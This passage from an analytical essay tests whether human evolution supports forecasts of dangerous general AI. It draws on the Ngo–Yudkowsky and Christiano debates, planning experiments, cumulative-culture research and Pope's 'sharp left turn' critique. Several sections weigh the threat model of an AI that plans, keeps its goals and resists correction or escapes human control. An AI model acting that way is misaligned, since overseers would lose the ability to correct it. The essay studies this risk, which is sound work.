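The record of *Homo erectus* gives this objection some support. *The Evolution of Intelligence* says that the species hunted large game over long distances, kept stable seasonal home bases, and had spread as far as Southeast Asia by 1.6 million years ago. No chimpanzee population has had to cope with such a range of climates and habitats. However, the spread could be a result of general ability as well as a cause of it. The chapter also says that *Homo erectus* could not yet think abstractly or reflect on its own thinking. Apart from solid evidence of controlled fire at about 800,000 years ago, it finds few new kinds of intelligent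 behaviour during the long period of handaxe use. Ancestral life probably did reward planning over days or seasons with familiar materials, but that is very different from planning a ten-year project to build a reactor based on a theory about particles nobody can see.

In his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo used the tasks early humans faced to question the forecast about AI. He said that humans evolved to do things rather like taking over the world, such as taking over the tribe, but that selection had optimised their brains "very little for doing science". He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at seizing power. He also thought that emotions and reward signals from our evolutionary past drive people to pursue goals, and that a system without them might be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He contrasted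 mathematics with running a company, which requires motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

Yudkowsky accepted Ngo's remark about science as literally true "in a certain broad sense", but thought Ngo underestimated how much science and power-seeking have in common. Mathematicians set themselves goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Designing an experiment also takes planning, because the scientist has to search for a set-up that would distinguish between two hypotheses. Yudkowsky conceded that the level of ability matters. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were at the level of a "village idiot", but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

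Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that science involves planning, but a system can plan experiments without wanting power. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest against the later step in the argument, from general planning to resisting human control. He agreed that evolution isn't the only reason people want power, but if much of that desire came from ancestral politics, an AI with a different training history might lack it.

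The objection is less effective against premise 1, and in one way it helps Yudkowsky. If selection did almost nothing to make people good at science, their success at it is a striking case of transfer, the spread of ability to tasks unlike the ones that selection rewarded. Ngo's argument requires transfer to be lopsided, so that an aptitude for politics leads to an aptitude for physics but not the reverse. That may be so, but human evolution can't settle it, because it is an example of only the first direction.

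### Did selection change course?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different objection in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), an essay about whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden leap. He argued that the rapid rise of humans does not show that AI will leap, because for most of the time evolution was not selecting for technological ability. The tasks a chimpanzee faces have little to do with designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it wouldn't be surprising if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at all three. Selection also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. When circumstances change and a nearly useless skill becomes valuable, selection improves it quickly. AI developers will be looking for useful abilities the whole time, so Christiano expected their progress to be smoother.

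His account is consistent with premise 1 for most of the past, when selection favored other traits, but supports it less for the later stages. If people became good at technology after it had begun to help them survive and reproduce, then part of what looks like transfer was ordinary selection for that ability.

One reply comes from Yudkowsky's sketch of human evolution in his talks with Ngo, in which intelligence became general while the selection criterion and the savannah stayed the same. He gives a fuller answer in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript that opens with his comments on the essay. He writes there that evolution was optimising neither chimpanzees nor humans for generality, and that humans "just wandered into" a region of possible designs where abilities spread widely. He concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different if developers aim at generality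 from the start.

Yudkowsky also accuses Christiano of arguing from ignorance. He says Christiano pointed out that AI development differs from evolution, then went back to assuming smooth progress without explaining how the difference would produce it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already asked each side in such debates to write down a curve of returns on investment in intelligence, so that it could be checked against history and proved wrong.

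The claim about the savannah is doubtful as natural history. The African climate was unstable, if Potts is right, and *Homo erectus* spread beyond Africa. Early humans also had to deal with other humans, who became harder to outwit as they grew cleverer. Yudkowsky's own sketch depends on this increasing difficulty.

The criterion did stay constant, but almost by definition, because selection always favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala makes the related point that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and the favoured traits can change. A thick coat and a quick mind may both raise fitness, at different times and for different reasons. Christiano's point was about which traits selection favoured, so a constant criterion doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky can still say that none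 of these changes ever led selection to favour spaceflight.

Christiano's argument also depends on why other animals never developed the skills that he says selection neglected. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo focuses on cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He gives a 45% chance that other animals lack them mainly because selection did not directly favour them, as the argument requires. Selection might not favour language, for example, because it needs both a speaker and a listener who trusts what he hears. But altruism overcame similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives, so Ngo finds it odd that early forms of culture never appeared if they were even more useful.

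Ngo gives 40% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills aren't much use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human. If the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the skill passes through twice as many learners on average before someone gets it wrong, so a small improvement in memory or attention could suddenly make culture worth having. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that these skills are too complex for such animals to acquire. He calls all three figures very rough.

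He also suggests an imaginary experiment in which breeders select, in every generation, the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would advance much more steadily than humans did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a leap like the one humans made, because some abilities may be of little use until others are in place, however steadily the breeders select for them.

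## What humans generalised

Premise 2 is that selection produced general planning. People certainly succeed at things that selection never rewarded, but calling them general planners can mean at least four things:

- they learn new domains, such as chess, surgery or tax law;
- they search ahead within a domain, working out what an action leads to and what that leads to in turn;
- they pursue a goal for years;
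- they pursue one consistent set of goals throughout their lives.

A mind can have some of these abilities without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, searches many moves ahead, but only in Go. In a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky described systems like it as more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, meaning they choose actions more purely for their predicted results. In his conversations with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined an AI that reasons powerfully about experiments lasting a few days but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a month, because nobody trained it to keep track of anything for that long.

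Building a reactor requires people to work in new domains, search for solutions and persist for several years, but they don't need to have the same goals at sixty as at twenty.

### Learning new domains

People are very good at learning skills their ancestors were never selected for. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved an organ for reading, but most adults can read. Cars are much newer, and ordinary people learn to drive them faster than any of their ancestors could run.

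One objection to premise 2 is that most people couldn't build a rocket, even if they tried. A good surgeon usually makes a poor lawyer, so the enormous range of human skills belongs to the species more than to any one person. A defender of the premise can answer that the same newborn could have become either a surgeon or a lawyer, depending on her education. That seems right, and it is enough for the premise, which is about what the brain can learn.

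Human ability is still uneven, and people seem to have an advantage at the kinds of tasks their ancestors faced. Children learn to speak without lessons, and almost anyone can pick ripe strawberries. Calculus takes years to learn and many students who try it fail, and very few people can design a rocket engine.

### Looking ahead in a board game

Psychologists have long used chess to study how far ahead people think, but the game is so complicated that they struggle to predict an individual player's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins.

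The researchers wrote a computer model of a player. It gives each position a quick score by counting features on the board, such as pieces that are close to making a row. It then explores the most promising continuations, drops the poor ones and updates its scores. It also overlooks some features at random, as a distracted person might. The researchers fitted the model's settings to each participant's moves. With 40 people playing one another, the model correctly predicted about 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than random guesses among the empty squares would. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, ten players tended to look at the squares that the model visited in its search, which suggests that they were imagining moves there.

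Planning depth in this study is the length of the best line of play that the model finds, counting both players' moves. Estimates ranged from four to six moves, so a typical player considered two or three of her own. When 30 people played five sessions each, their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63% against them. The researchers credited 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who had each played at least 100 games in their own time.

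The model's estimates of how far ahead people looked are probably too high. Participants reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower depths. The model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing, whereas people tend to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave it a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell, but the effect of practice remained.

*Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, discusses an old dispute about whether experts succeed by looking ahead or by recognising patterns. The results are compatible with both explanations. Better players were also better at reconstructing from memory the features of a position that mattered for winning, and this may have let them evaluate more positions in the same time. If so, part of their deeper planning came from knowledge that is useful only in this game. The study did not test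 whether they planned better outside the game. Wei Ji Ma, the senior researcher, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

People who had just learned an unfamiliar four-in-a-row game looked ahead through possible moves, and a few hours of practice made them look further ahead. Skill at this game would have been no use to foragers, so this is modest but direct evidence of planning in a domain that natural selection never rewarded.

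### Stopping at a loss

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With two options at each step, there are 256 possible eight-step plans, so people have to ignore most of them. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) investigated which plans people ignore.

The study's 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From any box, each key always led to the same next box, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers started from a random box and had two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. On half the trials, they had to choose the whole sequence before moving.

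Some moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the volunteer's group, and could be followed by a gain of 140. In the group with a loss of 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided it. In the group with a loss of 70, accepting the loss and then collecting the gain left a volunteer 70 ahead, so avoiding the loss could mean earning less. Volunteers in all three groups tended to stop evaluating a route once it reached the large loss, and they did so about as much when stopping could reduce their earnings as when it could not. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the tendency to stop was stronger after a large loss than after other moves.

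Volunteers in the last group could overcome this reflex when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain that followed. With one move left, they also chose to lose 20 instead of gaining 20 about 40% of the time, apparently because the losing move led to a box that had often come just before a big win.

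Their choices were still consistent with planning. A model that examined every sequence to the end matched 77% of them, and adding the two reflexes and a general tendency to stop early raised this to 91%. A model with limited look-ahead fitted far better than one that only repeated moves that had been rewarded. Cutting a search short is often sensible, and chess programs do it with unpromising lines, but people kept doing it when it cost them money.

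### Apes and ravens

Some researchers think other animals can plan too, which would mean planning is older than the ancestral tasks. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained five bonobos and five orangutans to get food out of an apparatus with a tool. They then blocked the apparatus, let the apes handle suitable and unsuitable tools, and sent them to a waiting room for an hour. *Apes save tools for future use* (2006) reports that the apes took suitable tools away and brought them back more often than chance would predict. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, and a bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 when the delay was 14 hours.

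The apes might have just linked the tool with food. To check, Mulcahy and Call rewarded four other apes for bringing back the right tool without showing them the apparatus. Two never brought it and the others seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the beginnings of planning were in place at least 14 million years ago, before the ancestors of humans and orangutans separated. But Call said in Science Update's *Ape Planning* (2006) that the apes had not shown the depth of thought about the future that people do.

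The psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis, in *The evolution of foresight*, were more sceptical. They ranked memory systems by how flexibly an animal can use them to prepare for the future, and placed episodic memory, the memory of particular events, at the top. They thought the apes could have formed a habit of picking up the right tool over repeated trials, without imagining the next morning. Later results were mixed. In 2008 Mathias and Helena Osvath reported that chimpanzees and orangutans would forgo an immediate treat for a tool they could use later. The same year, Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck found that chimpanzees did not save tokens to exchange for food an hour later.

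Ravens have prompted a similar argument. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone and to trade a token for food, neither of which ravens do in the wild. When the birds were offered a tray of objects while the box or the trading partner was absent, they usually picked the useful one and kept it, in some trials for 17 hours. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf replied that these objects had already earned the ravens food, so the birds may just have valued them. In 2018 the biologist Johan Lind showed with a computer simulation that a learner with no world model could produce results like those of the apes and ravens if objects take on some of the value of what they lead to.

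In 2020, Markus Boeckle and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that New Caledonian crows choose tools for later use just because they like useful tools in general. They showed each crow one of two apparatuses, offered it five objects a few minutes later, and then made it wait again before using the apparatus. The crows chose the tool that suited the apparatus they had seen, even though other objects on offer had been useful before, so a general liking for useful tools can't easily explain their choices.

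Some birds and apes probably plan a little, over hours and with familiar equipment. Yudkowsky's *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007) considers a much longer span. It traces how a squirrel that eats a nut today has more offspring months later, through digestion, storing fat, surviving the winter and mating. Yudkowsky wrote that only humans can imagine causal chains that long, abstract and varied. The animal experiments don't contradict him, because none required an ape or crow to combine knowledge from several domains over months.

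### Keeping a goal for years

People can imagine a distant outcome without working towards it. In the 1980s, John Norcross and Dominic Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. After a week, 77% were still keeping them, but after two years only 19% were. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average, and those who finished took 55. Still, a thesis takes several years' work, so the students had pursued a distant goal with some success, though they had supervisors and deadlines.

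In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon argued that people sometimes pursue their goals strategically but don't do so automatically. She was answering a blogger's example of a man who wants above all to become a great comedian and so watches old Garfield cartoons. A strategic person, she wrote, would ask what he was trying to achieve and how he could tell whether he was getting closer. He would find out how others had done it, test several methods and put most of his effort into whatever worked best. Her evidence was everyday observation, and it mainly shows that people neglect an ability they have, since the would-be comedian could follow her advice if someone suggested it.

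Elias Schmied argues that long-term planning is a collection of separate habits that people learn from one another, with no general planning method underneath. He suspects that someone who orders a cake a week ahead has just picked up the idea that one orders cakes in advance, rather than searched a model of the future for a way to eat cake. He thinks teenagers look at universities because people their age do, or because it fits the sort of person they would like to be.

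When a cake arrives a week after it was ordered, it is hard to see how a brain could work out which of the thousands of things the person did that week led to it. Schmied argues that it doesn't have to. In his account, people whose habits happened to achieve things gained status and others copied them, so goal-directed habits spread over thousands of years. He infers that there may be no simple core of planning for an AI to acquire either.

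His evidence is mostly introspection, and he admits considerable uncertainty. The cake example is also weaker than it looks, because a person who knows how shops and telephones work can infer that a call today will produce a cake next week, even if she has never been rewarded for making such a call. Schmied asks where she got that knowledge, and much of it probably did come from other people. But she can also use it to cancel the order or send the cake to her sister, which a habit of ordering cakes would not let her do.

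The experiments described above don't settle the matter. The volunteers who moved between boxes searched ahead without a custom to follow, but they were planning over seconds, and Schmied accepts that people have general methods for dealing with their immediate surroundings. A better test would give people a distant goal and an obstacle that their society has no custom for handling, then see whether they found a way round it.

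### Keeping one set of goals

People do worst at having a single, consistent set of goals. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar value, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but, when asked to name a price for each, put the higher price on the riskier one. The two psychologists found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Someone who acted on both preferences could keep trading the bets back and forth and lose money each time.

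Goals also change with age, and people tend not to expect it. For a study published in 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people reported more change over the past ten years than people ten years younger predicted for the next ten.

Conflict also occurs at any given moment. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander suggests that what he calls "I" may be a planning module, which makes long-term plans and has to compete with older instincts, such as the urge to eat crisps now. Which one prevails depends partly on which has had more success in the past. He says he doesn't know how true this is. If it is roughly right, he thinks AI systems could also go through a stage of weak will, because training would build a planner on top of reflexes that at first work better than the planner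 does.

Premise 2 can be true despite all this, because a person whose goals conflict can still plan a route to Lisbon. The argument about AI systems resisting correction is easier to challenge on these grounds, because it requires a system to keep the same goal long enough, and firmly enough, to protect it.

### Fragments of consequentialism

When Ngo asked Yudkowsky for the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans, Yudkowsky replied that they contain "fragments of consequentialism", or pieces that together imperfectly resemble it. He argued that human actions work because of these fragments, and only to the extent that together they resemble consequentialism.

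He offered a sign that the fragments are there. A human can get food in one environment and then get it again in a different one, so something inside him must be finding the movements that end in food. Yudkowsky applied the same test to a blender when he talked to Alexander. Blending apples well doesn't give a blender a goal, but he would begin to suspect it had one if it spat out oranges, climbed down from the counter and broke into the fridge for apples, and managed this in several different kitchens.

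An article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI alignment, divides consequentialism into four abilities: predicting outcomes, ranking them, searching for actions that lead to the better ones, and taking those actions. This division helps explain the failures above. The volunteers who avoided large losses had cut their search short. People who abandon a resolution to exercise can usually predict the results of exercise and rank them correctly, but fail to act.

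Many everyday examples support Yudkowsky. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, he describes someone who is about to drive to a supermarket for chocolate when the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply. She puts her car keys away and orders a chocolate pizza instead. Hardly anyone would drive to the shop anyway. Yudkowsky adds that the same people often get confused when they talk about goals explicitly, which may explain how Salamon's observations and his can both be true.

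The reply works well against the claim that people are too irrational to count as planners, but less well against Schmied. Reaching the same result from different starting points is a sign of outcome-directed search, but a thermostat also brings a room to 70°F from many different temperatures. A person who gets food in both the Arctic and the Amazon may be planning, or he may have learned local routines that other people developed by trial and error over centuries. In that case, other people did much of the search. The reply also risks explaining everything, since a defender can attribute every success to the fragments and every failure to the gaps between them. It can be tested only where conditions are new to the person and to everyone he could have copied.

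### Who planned the Moon landing?

Soares uses the Apollo programme as an example of human abilities that generalised far beyond what natural selection rewarded. The first Moon landing took eight years and involved some 400,000 people.

Individuals did some remarkable planning. In 1961 many NASA engineers wanted to land a large spacecraft on the Moon and fly the whole thing home, which would have needed a rocket far bigger than any in existence. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, argued for leaving the heavy return craft in orbit around the Moon and sending down only a small lander. The lander would not have to carry the fuel for the trip home down to the surface and back up. He bypassed several managers to press the idea, and NASA adopted it in 1962. Others had thought of it first, including the engineer Yuri Kondratyuk decades earlier. But nobody had tried it,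 so Houbolt had to compare the plans by predicting what would happen.

In August 1968, the lunar lander was behind schedule and threatened to delay everything else in the Apollo programme. George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending Apollo 8, the second crewed flight, around the Moon without a lander, and it flew that December. His plan is hard to explain as a learned habit, because the problem had no standard solution and he found another way to pursue the same goal.

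Most of the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo had narrower tasks. Seamstresses sewed the spacesuits, and factory workers wove the guidance computer's program by hand, threading wires through or around tiny magnetic rings. The work took great skill, which many of them had learned for the job, but they didn't need to know how to reach the Moon. Division of labour combined thousands of short plans into one that no single person could have held in mind. Everyone also relied on physics and mathematics inherited from earlier generations.

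The Moon programme's persistence came largely from institutions. John F. Kennedy set the goal in 1961 but told the head of NASA the following year that he was "not that interested in space"; he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, who led the development of the rocket, had wanted to explore space since he was a teenager and had built missiles for Nazi Germany. Many others presumably wanted a salary. These people did not share a consistent set of goals, but budgets, contracts and a public deadline kept the programme working towards a Moon landing after Kennedy's death in 1963 and after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967.

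All these parts were used together in the last minutes of the descent, when the lander's computer raised an alarm the crew didn't recognise. A few weeks earlier, flight controllers had called off a practice landing over a similar alarm when they could safely have continued. The flight director had then ordered them to study every possible alarm, and a young engineer named Jack Garman had written out a list. Garman now advised that the landing could go on. Meanwhile, Armstrong saw that the computer was taking them towards a crater surrounded by boulders, and flew on until he found somewhere flatter.

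Garman and Armstrong were planning, over seconds, in a situation no human had been in before. This is strong evidence that humans can learn new domains and search ahead in them. The landing is much weaker evidence that one person will keep pursuing a single goal for eight years, because NASA did not depend on anyone doing so. However, people also designed NASA, and people can plan around their own weaknesses, as when someone sets a deadline because she knows she would otherwise put the work off. No other animal is known to do this on the scale of a government agency.

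## How much of human planning comes from culture

The physics and mathematics that Apollo's engineers inherited are part of cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that build up over generations until they exceed what one person could invent. Many researchers who study cumulative culture think it explains human achievements better than individual planning does. If they are right, much of what premise 2 attributes to natural selection came from culture.

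In *The cultural niche* (2011), Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue against Pinker's view that people use causal reasoning to work out how to live in each new habitat. They accept that humans are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but they think nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. Henrich later expanded the argument into a book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2015).

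### Lost in the Arctic

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, took two ships to look for the North West Passage, the sea route round the top of North America. No earlier British polar expedition had been better equipped, and the ships carried a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped them at King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the crews abandoned the ships and set out on foot. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd's essay for general readers, *Culture*.

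The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for centuries. In winter, hunters in the region looked for the holes that seals keep open in the ice to breathe. A hunter smelled the hole to check that a seal still used it, felt the shape of the space below with a curved piece of antler, and left a bit of down over the opening. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved and he could strike. To wait that long, he needed clothes of caribou skin taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and boots with a double stitch that kept out water. There were no trees to burn, so his family cooked and melted ice over seal-fat lamps.

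Franklin's men had the same kind of brains as the Netsilik, and Boyd concludes that two years was too short for them to acquire the knowledge they lacked. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903 and had the Netsilik teach him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive a dog team. His expedition went on to complete the passage.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Franklin. Amundsen had to feed six companions, while Franklin's officers had to feed more than a hundred men. The Netsilik lived in small groups because the region is poor in food even by Arctic standards, so a hundred skilled hunters camping together might also have starved. Amundsen also planned well, since he saw which skills he needed and looked for people who could teach him.

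In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost the kayak, the bow and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. The streams were full of fish that they could not catch efficiently, but for about forty years nobody managed to remake the tools. Around 1862 some Inuit arrived from Baffin Island with all three, and the Polar Inuit adopted them at once. Their earlier failure is better evidence than that of stranded sailors, because they were at home in the Arctic and remembered the tools they had lost.

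### Search without understanding

Henrich's best-known example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people scrape, grate and wash it, leave it to stand for days, and then bake it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide does harm over many years. A cook who tried only boiling it would notice nothing wrong, so she would do better to follow custom than to trust her own experiment.

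A custom like this can develop without anyone predicting its effects. Boyd and colleagues describe a hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker, tapers less, and has differently plaited sinew on its back. The hunter copies all three features, although only the plait matters, and his next bow is better. Starting from a decent bow also helps, because a small random change to one improves it about half the time, while a large change seldom does. Over generations, people who copy success and tinker can produce a bow that none of them could have designed, through a search that is directed by outcomes but requires little planning from anyone involved.

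Copying can't entirely replace individual learning, however, even in the models of Boyd and colleagues. In simple mathematical models, imitators spread at first because they avoid the effort of learning for themselves. As their numbers grow, more of them copy other imitators, and some of the information is out of date because conditions have changed. Imitation keeps spreading until imitators do no better than individual learners, and by then the population is no better off than before anyone imitated. Culture makes the population better off only if it also helps people find better methods, for instance by letting them copy when a problem is hard and learn for themselves when it is easy.

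The kayak keel of West Greenland came from both planning and luck. Hunters there could not shoot from a kayak, because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his boat, which did not help, and then fastened a partly submerged board to the stern, like a European rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him badly and, out of embarrassment, hid their boards below the waterline, where the boards worked. Reimer had a goal, compared methods and borrowed an idea from another kind of boat, but the decisive improvement, putting the board fully underwater, was an accident.

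*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a different objection to Henrich's reading of manioc. People can follow a recipe blindly while conditions stay the same, but if the usual materials run out, or an old tool has to do a new job, they will often need to know why the method worked. The Polar Inuit may be an example, since they knew what a kayak was for but not how to build one. Blind copying also limits how far a method can improve. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* considers the crude spears that some chimpanzees make by biting the ends of branches. Better biting would make the spears sharper, but biting also crushes and wets the fibres, which limits how sharp they can get. To get past that limit, someone would have to use a different physical effect, such as the cutting edge of a stone.

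### Children, apes and a rolling wheel

If humans' main advantage over other apes is learning from others, it might appear early in life. In a 2007 paper in *Science*, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. In tests about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger, the children and the chimpanzees both got about two thirds right. In social tests, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third.

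Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the testers were human, which gave the children the advantage of dealing with their own species. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues found that children and apes did about equally well on physical problems at two, but that by four the children were ahead on those as well. The tests can't show whether this is because a human brain takes longer to develop its own powers of reasoning or because the children had by then spent two more years learning from adults.

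Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in 2019 whether a device can improve without anyone understanding it. They used a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. French students, arranged in 14 chains of five, had five tries each at making it go faster. Everyone after the first student saw the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. The average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first students in the chains to about 146 for the fifth, and the highest possible was about 154. The students then judged which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The average score was 4.6 for the first students and 4.5 for the fifth.

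In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels any faster. A wheel's speed depended on how far the weights were from the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass was. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other, apparently because they no longer tried settings that would have revealed the other factor's effect.

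Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and came to the opposite conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They think people pass on technology by reasoning about how objects work, which lets them reconstruct a method instead of just copying it. They explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding rose in their chains as the wheel improved.

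A third group ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They scored the participants' written theories as well as their answers to the ten questions. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Scores on the ten questions were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the questions were a poor measure, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. If so, Derex's students may have understood more than their scores suggest. Better theories may not have caused the faster wheels, however, since someone who has inherited a fast wheel also has a better example to write about.

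Derex's students also searched selectively, tending to put the weights where they would help the wheel accelerate. Derex and colleagues say that this must have sped up the improvement. In another experiment, people with no experience of making baskets managed to make them. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* suggests that they could plan a basket because they could predict the effects of what they did. Together, the experiments suggest that a chain of people can produce a better object than its members can explain, but that they do it faster because each of them has some idea of what will work.

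### Bees and chimpanzees

Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that there were no convincing cases of animals gradually building up behaviour too complex for individuals to learn alone. Two experiments published in March 2024 showed that some animals can at least learn from others what they fail to work out for themselves.

Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red one to reach sugar solution. Bees given the box for up to 24 days never solved it. The researchers trained some demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, then paired them with untrained bees. Five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps without being rewarded for the first.

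Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

In both experiments, humans invented the trick, and no bee or chimpanzee built a harder one on top of it. The animals could pass on a skill, but they did not show cumulative culture. They may have lacked the individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* argues that social learning can't take hold reliably when individuals know too little, because their behaviour gives others nothing worth copying. It also cites findings that cumulative culture appears only above certain levels of individual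 problem-solving. If that holds for human ancestors, culture depended on individual intelligence rather than replacing it.

### Pope's argument

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to reject the comparison between human evolution and AI altogether. He argues that the jump in human abilities had a cause that does not exist in AI development, so it is not evidence for a "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a sudden jump in AI abilities beyond human control.

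In most species, he says, what an animal learns dies with it. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes those slightly each time. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection makes one. Culture allowed some of this learning to survive. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of it, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Brains had been improving steadily all along, and progress accelerated when culture let learning accumulate across generations.

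AI developers have no such obstacle to remove. Gradient descent stores what a network learns in its parameters, and developers spend most of their computing power on that learning. They don't delete the network after billions of steps and then make one small adjustment to its design. Pope admits that developers usually train each new model from scratch, but each one uses much more computing power than the last, so even perfect reuse of earlier training would not produce a jump like the human one. He compares people who worry about a repeat of human evolution to car makers who worry that their cars will explode because a rival's do, when the rival uses landmines as hubcaps.

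The figures are only illustrative, because one update in one brain is hard to compare with a step of selection, which reflects the lives and deaths of a whole population. Most of the argument is about speed, which the four premises don't depend on. But Pope also makes a claim that affects premise 2. He says that human generality came from generations of people widening the range of things there were to learn, partly through science, and not from a small change to the brain. He infers that AI systems won't suddenly become more general unless their training data becomes broader too.

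### Two replies to Pope

Pope's essay won first prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, called its account of evolution somewhere between speculative and wrong. He wrote that animals have many ways to pass on more than genes, including parental teaching, imitation, and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. These make up about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of the monkey brain, and Kulveit thinks they could help parents pass a great deal of information to their offspring. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that they took so long to evolve to benefit from it.

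Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas and practices began to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world in which reciting a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes a human ancestor 50% fitter. Our ancestors could have been able to copy the string for a million years and still have gained nothing until somebody stumbled on it. That kind of history would produce sudden jumps. Kulveit claims only that nobody understands the human transition well enough to rule it out.

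Several of his examples are weak, because a beaver that inherits a dam doesn't inherit knowledge of how to improve it. Monkeys also imitate rather little, despite their mirror neurons. But the bees and chimpanzees support his main point, since both could pass on a skill they had failed to invent. Animals may have lacked a good enough memory, as Ngo's point about copying errors would suggest, or language, or the ability to invent anything worth copying. Only an inability to invent would support Yudkowsky's argument much. Kulveit's doubts therefore weaken confident arguments from human evolution on either side, and like Pope, he distrusts strong conclusions from it.

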